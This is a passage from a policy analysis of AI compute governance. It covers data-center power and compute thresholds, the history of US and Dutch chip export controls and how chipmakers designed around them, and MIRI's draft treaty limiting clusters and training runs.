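Thresholds set in megawatts or computing capacity cover large inference sites, which a training threshold leaves out. If a treaty aims to limit only the training of new models, these thresholds will also catch sites it isn't meant to limit. The treaty should still register those sites, since their owners could switch the chips to training without construction.

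Non-AI loads are a bigger problem for rules based on megawatts. New York's order covers computing equipment for storage, cloud services and content delivery, whether or not it runs AI, according to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*. But the order exempts sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. A state that wanted to control AI could not safely copy the research exemption, because a developer might argue that a cluster for training experimental models is a research facility.

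Sanders's bill handles non-AI loads better. Its 20-megawatt threshold, the same figure the US energy department chose for large grid connections, applies only to sites that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or have liquid cooling that reaches individual components. Twenty kilowatts is a sensible dividing line today because it is well above a typical rack outside AI and well below an NVL72. A developer could still stay under it by putting only one air-cooled server with eight H100s, which draws about 10 kilowatts, in each rack, though the building would need more space and longer cables. The bill also covers any site used for AI "at scale", whatever its power. That would close this gap, but the bill doesn't define the phrase.

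Developers can also divide a large project into smaller ones. New York counts facilities on the same or adjoining land together. Three 45-megawatt data centers a few kilometers apart would each fall below its threshold, though they would total 135 megawatts. Epoch AI would probably count them as one data center if they had the same operator, because it usually groups buildings less than 10 kilometers apart.

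Ownership is harder to define. In Abilene, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, and Microsoft will own those in an expansion. Crusoe is the developer of both. A rule that adds up chips by owner would divide the total between two companies, while one that adds up power by developer would count a single project. Sanders's bill combines connected sites if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them, even if they have several tenants. That covers shell companies but not two unrelated owners who rent capacity to the same AI company. To identify that AI company, a government would also need the rental contracts.

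### Keeping a threshold up to date

**Indexing** changes the threshold automatically. To hold the computing allowed at one site constant, a 100-megawatt limit would have to shrink as chips improve:

limit after *t* years = 100 megawatts ÷ 1.4^*t*

After four years the limit would be 26 megawatts. That would allow 36 percent less computing than intended if computing per watt had grown 1.25-fold a year, and 71 percent more if it had grown 1.6-fold. The shrinking limit would also make some existing sites illegal unless their owners removed equipment. After about seven years it would reach 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that satellites can reliably find sites smaller than that.

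A threshold meant to single out the largest sites has to rise over time. If a rule's threshold had started at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and risen 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached about 1.4 million by late November 2026. Colossus 2, at 1.475 million by Epoch AI's late-November estimate, would have been the only site above it, and only just. New Carlisle, with about 800,000, would have fallen below it despite having eight times the capacity of the original threshold. Negotiators therefore have to agree on whether they fear a fixed amount of computing or the leading developers before they can choose how to index the threshold.

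Some researchers propose measuring training thresholds in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A rule might then refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and the result depends on which performance test is used. Companies with a lot to lose would have good reason to dispute the choice of test.

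**Scheduled review** leaves the decision to people, who can consider new safeguards as well as new chips. In a survey cited in the same article, US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law gave a clear interval, so a fixed date helps. US law also lets an agency issue some rules before taking public comments, which would make updates faster.

Giving officials the power to update a threshold does not ensure that they use it. The US order told the Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds regularly, but they had not changed by the time the order ended. The AI Act's 10^25 threshold is also unchanged, although the largest training runs far exceed it. Even when reviews happen on time, thresholds become outdated between them. The capacity of the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, so a threshold set to single out that site is too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11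 after two.

**Combining units** narrows what a rule covers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. A narrower state law in 2025 kept the 10^26 threshold and applied its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

When a rule requires both conditions, a developer can avoid it by not meeting one of them, and this may happen without the developer doing anything. If a training run costs $150 million today and the price of computing halves in two years, the same run will cost $75 million and fall outside a rule like Senate Bill 1047. This spares small companies paperwork, but the lower price doesn't make the model safer. A rule that applies when either condition is met would still cover that run, but it would also cover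 more harmless sites.

Inspectors can also check one unit against another. If an owner declares 20,000 Blackwell chips at a site with 119 megawatts of facility power, inspectors can calculate that the site could run about 40,000. The owner may have an innocent explanation, such as room for expansion, but inspectors would know which site to investigate. To detect smaller discrepancies, they would need the utility's meter readings or access to the site, because an estimate from satellite images can easily be wrong by 40 percent.

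## How long export controls on tools, memory and chips have lasted

Since 2019, governments have restricted China's access to lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and AI chips. These controls have been in place long enough to test whether rules last longer when they are anchored to inputs that are slow to build. If they do, the rules on machines should have needed the least revision and the rules on chips the most.

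An export control requires a company to get a government license before it sells listed goods to certain countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the list, which can also cover goods made abroad with US technology. For the most sensitive goods, the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse a license. The bureau can therefore change a control either by rewriting the list or by starting to grant licenses for goods still on it.

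| Start | What the rule covers | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands: EUV machines for China | None by December 2026 |
| October 2022 | US: AI chips, by performance and link speed | New test in October 2023 |
| October 2022 | US: tools for making advanced chips | More tools and countries in October 2023, more tools in December 2024 |
| September 2023 | Netherlands: newer immersion DUV machines | Extension to two older models in September 2024 |
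| October 2023 | US: AI chips, by performance and density | Easier licensing of some chips for China in January 2026 |
| October 2023 | US: the same chips, for Chinese companies' branches abroad | Still in force in May 2026 |
| December 2024 | US: high-bandwidth memory | Still on the list in November 2026 |
| January 2025 | US "diffusion rule": AI chips worldwide, and the weights of some models | No enforcement from May 2025, formal repeal in November 2026 |
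| January 2025 | US: advanced chips that fabs make for unapproved designers | Correction in February 2025, fewer exemptions in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | US: Nvidia's H20 chip | Reversal in summer 2025 |
| September 2025 | US: companies owned by blacklisted companies | Suspension from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 |
| January 2026 | US: case-by-case licensing of H200-class chips for China | – |
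| November 2026 | US: data centers that rent AI chips to Chinese companies | – |
| Not yet law | US MATCH Act: immersion DUV machines and their servicing | Still a bill on December 4, 2026 |

A revision does not always mean that a rule had failed. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) labels the February 2025 change a "correcting amendment".

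### Machines and memory

The control on EUV machines has lasted longest, about seven years and through two changes of US president. ASML's license to ship one to a Chinese customer lapsed in 2019, and the Dutch government has not issued another. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) credits the first Trump administration with seeking the restriction, which the Biden administration kept and built on.

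Controls on other chipmaking tools have changed more often. The US rules of October 2022 covered tools for advanced chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security added more types of equipment and extended the license requirement to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch rule covered only the newer immersion DUV machines, so Chinese fabs could keep buying slightly older ones until the Dutch government extended the rule to two of those models in September 2024.

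The MATCH Act, a bill with support from both US parties, would go further by stopping ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China and from servicing those already there. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and Chinese state media repeated the remark (People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026)).

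The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export control list in December 2024. The rule covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, which included every type of HBM in production at the time. New generations are faster, so the rule covers them without an update. The entry was still on the list almost two years later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

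### How Nvidia designed around the first chip test

The US chip rule of October 7, 2022 applied only to chips that reached both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. TPP is the speed-times-bits score mentioned earlier, with speed in trillions of operations a second, so Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to Fortune (2023), the government chose the interconnect limit because fast links make chips especially suitable for large clusters.

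The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing only the link. The A800 was an A100 with its link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia said that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so the chip was ready no later than a few weeks after the rule. Nvidia had a head start because the government had told it in August 2022 to stop selling its best chips to China. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower link.

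The slower link made little difference to training. Suppose a chip spends 90 seconds of every 100 calculating and 10 waiting for data from other chips. If its link slows from 600 to 400, the 10 seconds become 15, and the same work takes 105 seconds instead of 100. A developer can reduce that loss by having the chip calculate while data is on its way. According to CSET's analysis of the rules that replaced the first test, the bureau concluded that chips like these offered "nearly comparable" training capability.

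On October 17, 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect limit and introduced performance density:

**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in square millimeters**

A data-center chip now needed a full license for China if it met either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

The first condition caught the A800 and H800, whatever their link speed. The second was meant to stop companies from selling more chips that were each a little weaker. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design into three, each part would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density, so it would still have needed a license. CSET points out that lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 without a density test would also have caught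 gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips, which the government did not want to control. The rule also adds together the chips on one circuit board, so designers could not avoid the rule by spreading the work over several small chips.

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the new rules as a signal to chip designers that special products for China weren't worth making, because later rules would restrict them too. Nvidia still made another China model, the H20. To avoid even the expedited license that the rules required for somewhat weaker chips, the H20 had to stay below a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density was about 2.9.

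| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | License for China, 2022 test | License for China, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not required | Not required |

The second test still limited computing speed much better than the first. The A800 had all of the A100's computing speed, while the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's. But neither test measured memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. That made the H20 good for inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on computing speed.

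### Decisions since 2025

Most changes to the chip controls since then have had little to do with technical loopholes. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and that summer the government agreed to grant licenses for the same, unchanged chip.

The diffusion rule was even shorter-lived. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, and it would have required licenses to export AI chips almost anywhere, with conditions that depended on the country. Most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the congressional watchdog, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later because the department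 had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The repeal came in November 2026, so the rule lasted 22 months on paper, though companies never had to comply with most of it.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls on chip exports to China that it had tightened in 2023. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is more than three times the limit that had caught the A800. The 2023 test still decided which chips needed a license, so anyone tracking only the thresholds would have missed the change.

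Under the new policy, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, the exporter must show that US customers will not have to wait longer, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the shipments of that product to US customers. If a company had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have about six times the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger.

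The rule of November 19, 2026 closed a gap that CSET had described three years earlier. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could rent them from foreign cloud providers. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) in total to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could be diverted to China.

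### Whether slow inputs explain the difference

| What the controls cover | First rule | Time until the first major change | Direction of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2019 | None in about 7 years | – |
| Other chipmaking tools | October 2022 | 12 months | Tighter each time |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | None in almost 2 years | – |
| AI chips, first test | October 2022 | 12 months | Tighter |
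| AI chips, second test | October 2023 | 18 months, with the H20 decision | Both ways |
| AI chips, diffusion rule | January 2025 | 4 months | Abandoned |

EUV fits the theory, but the other tools do not. The United States revised its first rules on those tools and on chips on the same day. The bureau replaced the chip test because it had failed, but it kept the tools on the first list and added others. A rule that grows this way can keep the same target for a long time, even if officials amend it every year.

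With so few cases, other explanations fit about as well as lead time or replacement time. One is that a rule may last longer when its threshold falls in a wide gap between products, whether or not those products are slow to make. No company sells a machine with a wavelength between those of EUV and the next best machines, so ASML cannot offer China one just below the limit. Chip designers, by contrast, can choose almost any speed, including one just below a limit. Immersion DUV machines come in a series of similar models, and the Dutch government had to change its threshold for them.

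Another explanation is financial. ASML had no EUV business in China to lose, and it now has more orders for the machines than it can fill. The chip controls put sales at risk, starting with $400 million that Nvidia had expected from China in one quarter of 2022. Companies that lose revenue because of a rule have a reason to design around it and lobby against it. ASML does have a large DUV business in China, and the current dispute over those machines looks more like the dispute over chips than like the limited opposition to the EUV controls.

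Controls may also last longer when more than one government has to agree to loosen them. Only the Netherlands can license EUV exports, but it restricts them partly to satisfy Washington, so both governments would probably have to change their minds before the control was loosened. The US president can loosen the chip controls alone. Governments can also suspend a rule for trade reasons, even if it has no technical fault. The US rule on companies owned by blacklisted ones had been in force for six weeks when, after a truce with China in late 2025, the United States suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

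Export controls also have two advantages over a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security can issue them without the public comment period that US agencies normally need, so it could replace a failed chip test within about a year. It can also act by surprise. When companies asked for more time to prepare for the 2022 rules, the bureau replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools and parts. Negotiating a treaty in public for years would give everyone much longer to stockpile.

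### The dispute over whether the controls worked

A rule can also stay the same while its effect fades, so how long a control has lasted is weak evidence that it works. The ban on EUV exports would still be in force if China began making chips with its own machines around 2030, and the HBM rule would outlast its purpose if CXMT reached large-scale production. For about four years, the chip rules restricted shipments to China but not the rental of the same chips abroad.

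Supporters point to China's shortage of computing hardware. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who call the chip shortage a main constraint. Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate in December 2025 that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. The high prices Chinese chipmakers pay for HBM also support this view, since they would not pay so much for memory they could easily get elsewhere.

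Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it gains from the controls it defends. Its comparison of Huawei with Nvidia also doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused, because Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia without them. Chinese models remain close behind American ones, which is a harder problem for supporters of the controls. In May 2026 Anthropic said the US lead was "at least several months" and blamed the small gap on smuggling, other loopholes, and Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. That may be right, but it makes the claim that the controls work hard to test, because supporters could treat a large lead as proof that they work and a small one as proof that they need tightening.

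Critics argue that the controls hurt US companies and help their Chinese rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Nvidia has as much at stake in opposing the controls as Anthropic has in supporting them. Chinese customers did turn to other suppliers, but they may have ended up with less computing capacity than they would have bought from Nvidia.

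Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain sooner. In 2023, CSET expected them to increase the pressure on Chinese companies to find domestic replacements. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. That is true, but the reply is less convincing for private buyers, who had little reason to choose a Huawei chip while they could still order Nvidia's best.

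Critics also say that the shortage of chips has led Chinese developers to use them more efficiently. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing, so the side with more chips should find more of these improvements. Both effects can be real, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. The evidence is fairly strong that the controls reduced the hardware China could get, but much weaker that they slowed its best models by more than a few months. A stated aim of the controls was to slow China's military use of AI. CSET called their effect on this "an open question" in 2023, and the evidence that either side has offered since is mostly about chips and commercial models.

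## Treaty proposals that limit chips, clusters and data centers

Treaty drafts would limit what AI hardware every member may build or how they may use it, whereas export controls cut particular countries off from hardware. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI's researchers believe that building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their agreement would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither was worried enough to sign.

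### Thresholds for training

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |

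These numbers are low. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 500 times the limit, and the EU threshold, which only triggers additional duties, is ten times the limit. A training run at the limit would cost about $1 million, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but uses FLOP as a proxy. Because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, MIRI chose a limit below the leading models of 2025, partly to allow for better algorithms in the one to two years it expected before the agreement took effect. It admits that the number is a gamble. If ratification took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, better algorithms would use up much of that allowance before the first inspection.

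### What 16 H100s can do

Outsiders cannot see how many FLOP a training run uses, so the draft adds a physical limit. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be at a declared site that inspectors monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on one job. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

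The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips average half their peak speed:

- Speed: 16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- Total in a year: 7.9 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP
- Time to reach the ban: 10^24 ÷ (2.5 × 10^23) ≈ 4 years

Scher and colleagues give two years instead of four because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who switches to 8 bits reaches each threshold in half the time.

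| Threshold | 16 H100s with 16-bit numbers | 16 H100s with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (reporting) | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of older models) | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on training) | 4 years | 2 years |

The limit on older models is the easiest ban to break in secret. Anyone can download the weights of a model already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and an owner with 16 H100s could take two and a half to five months to give it more training than the draft allows. The four-year figure is also less reassuring for an agreement that may last decades, because a patient owner has time to finish.

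The limit measures computing capacity, not the number of chips, so faster chips would not loosen it. Six of Nvidia's Blackwell chips stay just under the limit, while a server with eight exceeds it. But as chips improve, the largest legal cluster gets physically smaller, so an illegal one becomes easier to hide.

One critic wrote that a limit of 16 chips is far too low, calculating that 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known training runs, none of which has caused a catastrophe. The critic proposed 64 H100s instead, which would need about 50 years to reach that level even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. The drafters answered that the disagreement is mostly about the target, because they want to stop runs of 10^24 FLOP. With 64 H100s, such a run would take six months to a year. The critic's tenfold allowance for better algorithms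 is also small, because algorithms would improve that much in about two years at the threefold yearly rate that the draft cites.

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because few individuals own that many H100s, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident, and because a lower limit would be harder to enforce. They accept that the number might still have to fall to 8. They expect any cluster below about 100 chips to be quite hard to find, so the choice among 8, 16 and 64 makes little difference to inspectors. The choice mainly affects how long someone with a hidden cluster needs to train a model.

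### Finding chips and checking their use

Each government would have 120 days to find the clusters above the limit, bring them into declared sites and give the coalition a register of them. The government would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Satellites can find the largest sites but not two servers in an office. For small clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and sting operations against smugglers. MIRI concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. An appendix to the draft gives a slower, more believable schedule than the 120 days in the main text. Governments would register sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10, those with 100 by day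 100, and those with 16 only in the second year.

Smuggling makes the task harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters exactly at the limit of 16 H100s.

At large sites, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Colossus 2, running at half its peak 8-bit speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes. The draft would let inspectors measure a site's power use and network traffic, install cameras, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between servers, since training with 2025 methods moves much more data between chips than inference does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

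These checks are designed to distinguish training from inference, which the draft mostly allows. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for inference alone to speed up AI research much. That judgment now looks wrong. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a 2026 project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. If models that the draft allows can do the research that it bans, inspectors would have to examine what the models are working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive.

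### Chip production and breakout time

Inspectors would start monitoring new chips in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and would follow them through packaging, testing and assembly until they were installed in a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment. The rule for equipment would be stricter because a country that left the agreement could keep using it to make chips for many years, while AI chips themselves are useful for only a few. The United States and China could also cap yearly chip production at a level that allowed for replacements and modest growth, but the draft gives no number for this cap.

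These clauses depend more directly than anything else in the draft on inputs with long lead times. Two servers can be obtained almost immediately, but a secret supply of new chips would need a fab, lithography machines and memory.

Slow construction gives much less protection against a member that breaks the agreement openly, because the draft leaves existing data centers running. If the owner of a site like Colossus 2 expelled the inspectors, the chips there, running at half speed, could repeat the estimated computation for Grok 4's training in about four days. The other members would have to respond within days, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

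Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They rejected the idea because it would also end the safe uses of AI chips, and because they expect monitoring to work. The draft therefore relies on inspectors rather than on the longest delay that hardware could provide. That may be a sensible way to keep useful AI services, but it means replacement time protects members mainly against countries that never had many chips.

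A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but does not require them.

### Limits on research

The draft would also ban or monitor research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Without this clause, better algorithms would let a developer do more each year with the same number of FLOP. Approved runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an official list.

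To enforce the rule, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But they concede that a small group working on a new method with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. The hardware limits depend on this part of the agreement, but it has no physical anchor.

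The draft also restricts research on chip manufacturing and on faster or more efficient chips. If this restriction worked, a fixed limit in megawatts would no longer allow more computing each year. The restriction should be easier to enforce than the ban on algorithm research, because advanced chip manufacturing needs large companies and specialized factories that inspectors would already be watching.

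### Who can change the numbers

A body of technical experts would propose changes to the thresholds. In urgent cases, its director could immediately change the FLOP limits, the 16-chip limit or the list of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. It could amend the treaty's main text without asking the treaty's other members.

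This is a good answer to part of the pacing objection, since two governments can agree faster than a hundred, but the veto is its weak point. Suppose the director learned that new algorithms had made runs of 10^24 FLOP dangerous and cut the limit to 10^23 overnight. If either government objected, the limit would return to 10^24 a month later.

Some changes are also quicker to carry out than others. A lower FLOP limit applies to the next training run as soon as inspectors have the new number. If the council cut the cluster limit from 16 to 8, governments would have to find and move many more clusters, which could take longer than the decision.

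### An earlier cap and a reporting system

An earlier draft treaty from 2023 for a global compute cap also set its ban at 10^24 FLOP. It would have regulated all runs above 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's lower threshold. It set no numerical limit on clusters. Governments would have reported the locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft did not define "large".

That draft also defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Large training runs do most of their arithmetic on shorter numbers, usually 16-bit and more recently 8-bit, so a developer could have argued that its run used hardly any FLOP. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

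Members would have reviewed the ban at least once a year. A new agency would have adjusted both thresholds, but members would first have had to negotiate its creation. The treaty could have taken effect quickly, 60 days after the second ratification. With so few ratifications required, most countries might have remained outside it at first.

Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that chips first report how much computation they do, both to an international agency and to whoever is responsible for them. The agency and its member states would then agree on limits, which each state would make law. Changing the limits would not require a new treaty, and negotiators would have real data when they set them. But the system needs chips that can report reliably, and Ansari estimates that such meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread.

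Scher and colleagues outline a simpler preliminary stage in which the United States and China would confidentially tell each other every year where their data centers for the most consequential AI systems are and how much capacity they have. They would also notify each other of large training runs. Neither step needs new chips, but each side would have to check the other's reports with its own intelligence.

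### Where companies and governments stand in late 2026

On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures within days (Willison, 2026). They ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan (2026), the signatories want to be able to slow down if necessary. They do not ask for limits on chips, clusters or power.

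The heads of AI companies have moved in the same direction. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "we may have to pace" AI development to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

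In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new leading models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). But in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Instead, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. These measures concern how companies use their computers, not how many they own. On hardware, Amodei calls for keeping export controls on China. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

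IFP proposes conditional pacing, in which experts would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company did research of that kind, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. IFP also wants the government to pay for better verification methods, and it wants industry and government to build a data center whose use outsiders can fully check.

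IFP opposes broad bans on new data centers, such as the one in the Sanders bill. It argues that a ban would slow AI research but also take away computing that people could use for other problems, including safety. This is a strong argument against a ban meant to control only risky research, because most AI computing goes to inference. IFP also fears that politicians will rush into such bans if AI causes serious harm and no better plan is ready.

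However, a building ban is much easier to check, because inspectors can see a construction site but not a company moving chips from customer service to automated research. Until the verification methods exist, IFP's plan would depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. More data centers would also mean more chips that their owners could later switch to research. IFP wants to make data centers easier to build in the United States while tightening controls on rivals' access to chips and chipmaking tools, so its plan uses hardware's long build times to extend the US lead rather than to limit total computing.

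The United States and China, which would have to lead MIRI's agreement, have only begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and to open a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announcements includes a hardware limit. President Trump told the other leaders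 in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### Physical limits and political support

| Proposal | Physical limit | Slow input behind it | Can the numbers change without renegotiation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites; optional cap on chip production | Chip factories, their tools and memory | Yes, unless the United States or China objects |
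| 2023 compute-cap draft | None in numbers | The large clusters that training needs | Yes, through yearly reviews or a later agency |
| Keep the Future Human | Limits on computation, for an agency to set | Supply of advanced chips that can report their use | Yes, by agreement between the agency and members |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | None | No numbers yet |
| Amodei's plan | None in its five principles | Chips and tools under export controls | No hardware numbers to change |
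| IFP's plan | None on total computing | Chips and tools under export controls | Yes; experts would set thresholds for research |
| US–China dialogue | None | None | No numbers yet |

No government supports the proposals with the most detailed hardware limits, and the plans that company leaders support mostly limit activities rather than hardware. One reason may be that a hardware limit has an obvious cost for companies that are spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers. A promise to develop pacing tools costs these companies little until someone uses the tools.

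Export controls also affect what a treaty could offer China. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China would regain access to the best chips if it accepted inspections. That offer is most attractive while China cannot make enough advanced chips and memory itself, so each year of delay weakens it. If the agreement took effect only in early 2031, China might already have its own high-bandwidth memory and its first chips made with domestic EUV machines.

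## How algorithmic efficiency weakens limits on hardware

A treaty can limit how many chips or operations a developer uses, but developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Researchers describe the combined result as effective compute:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

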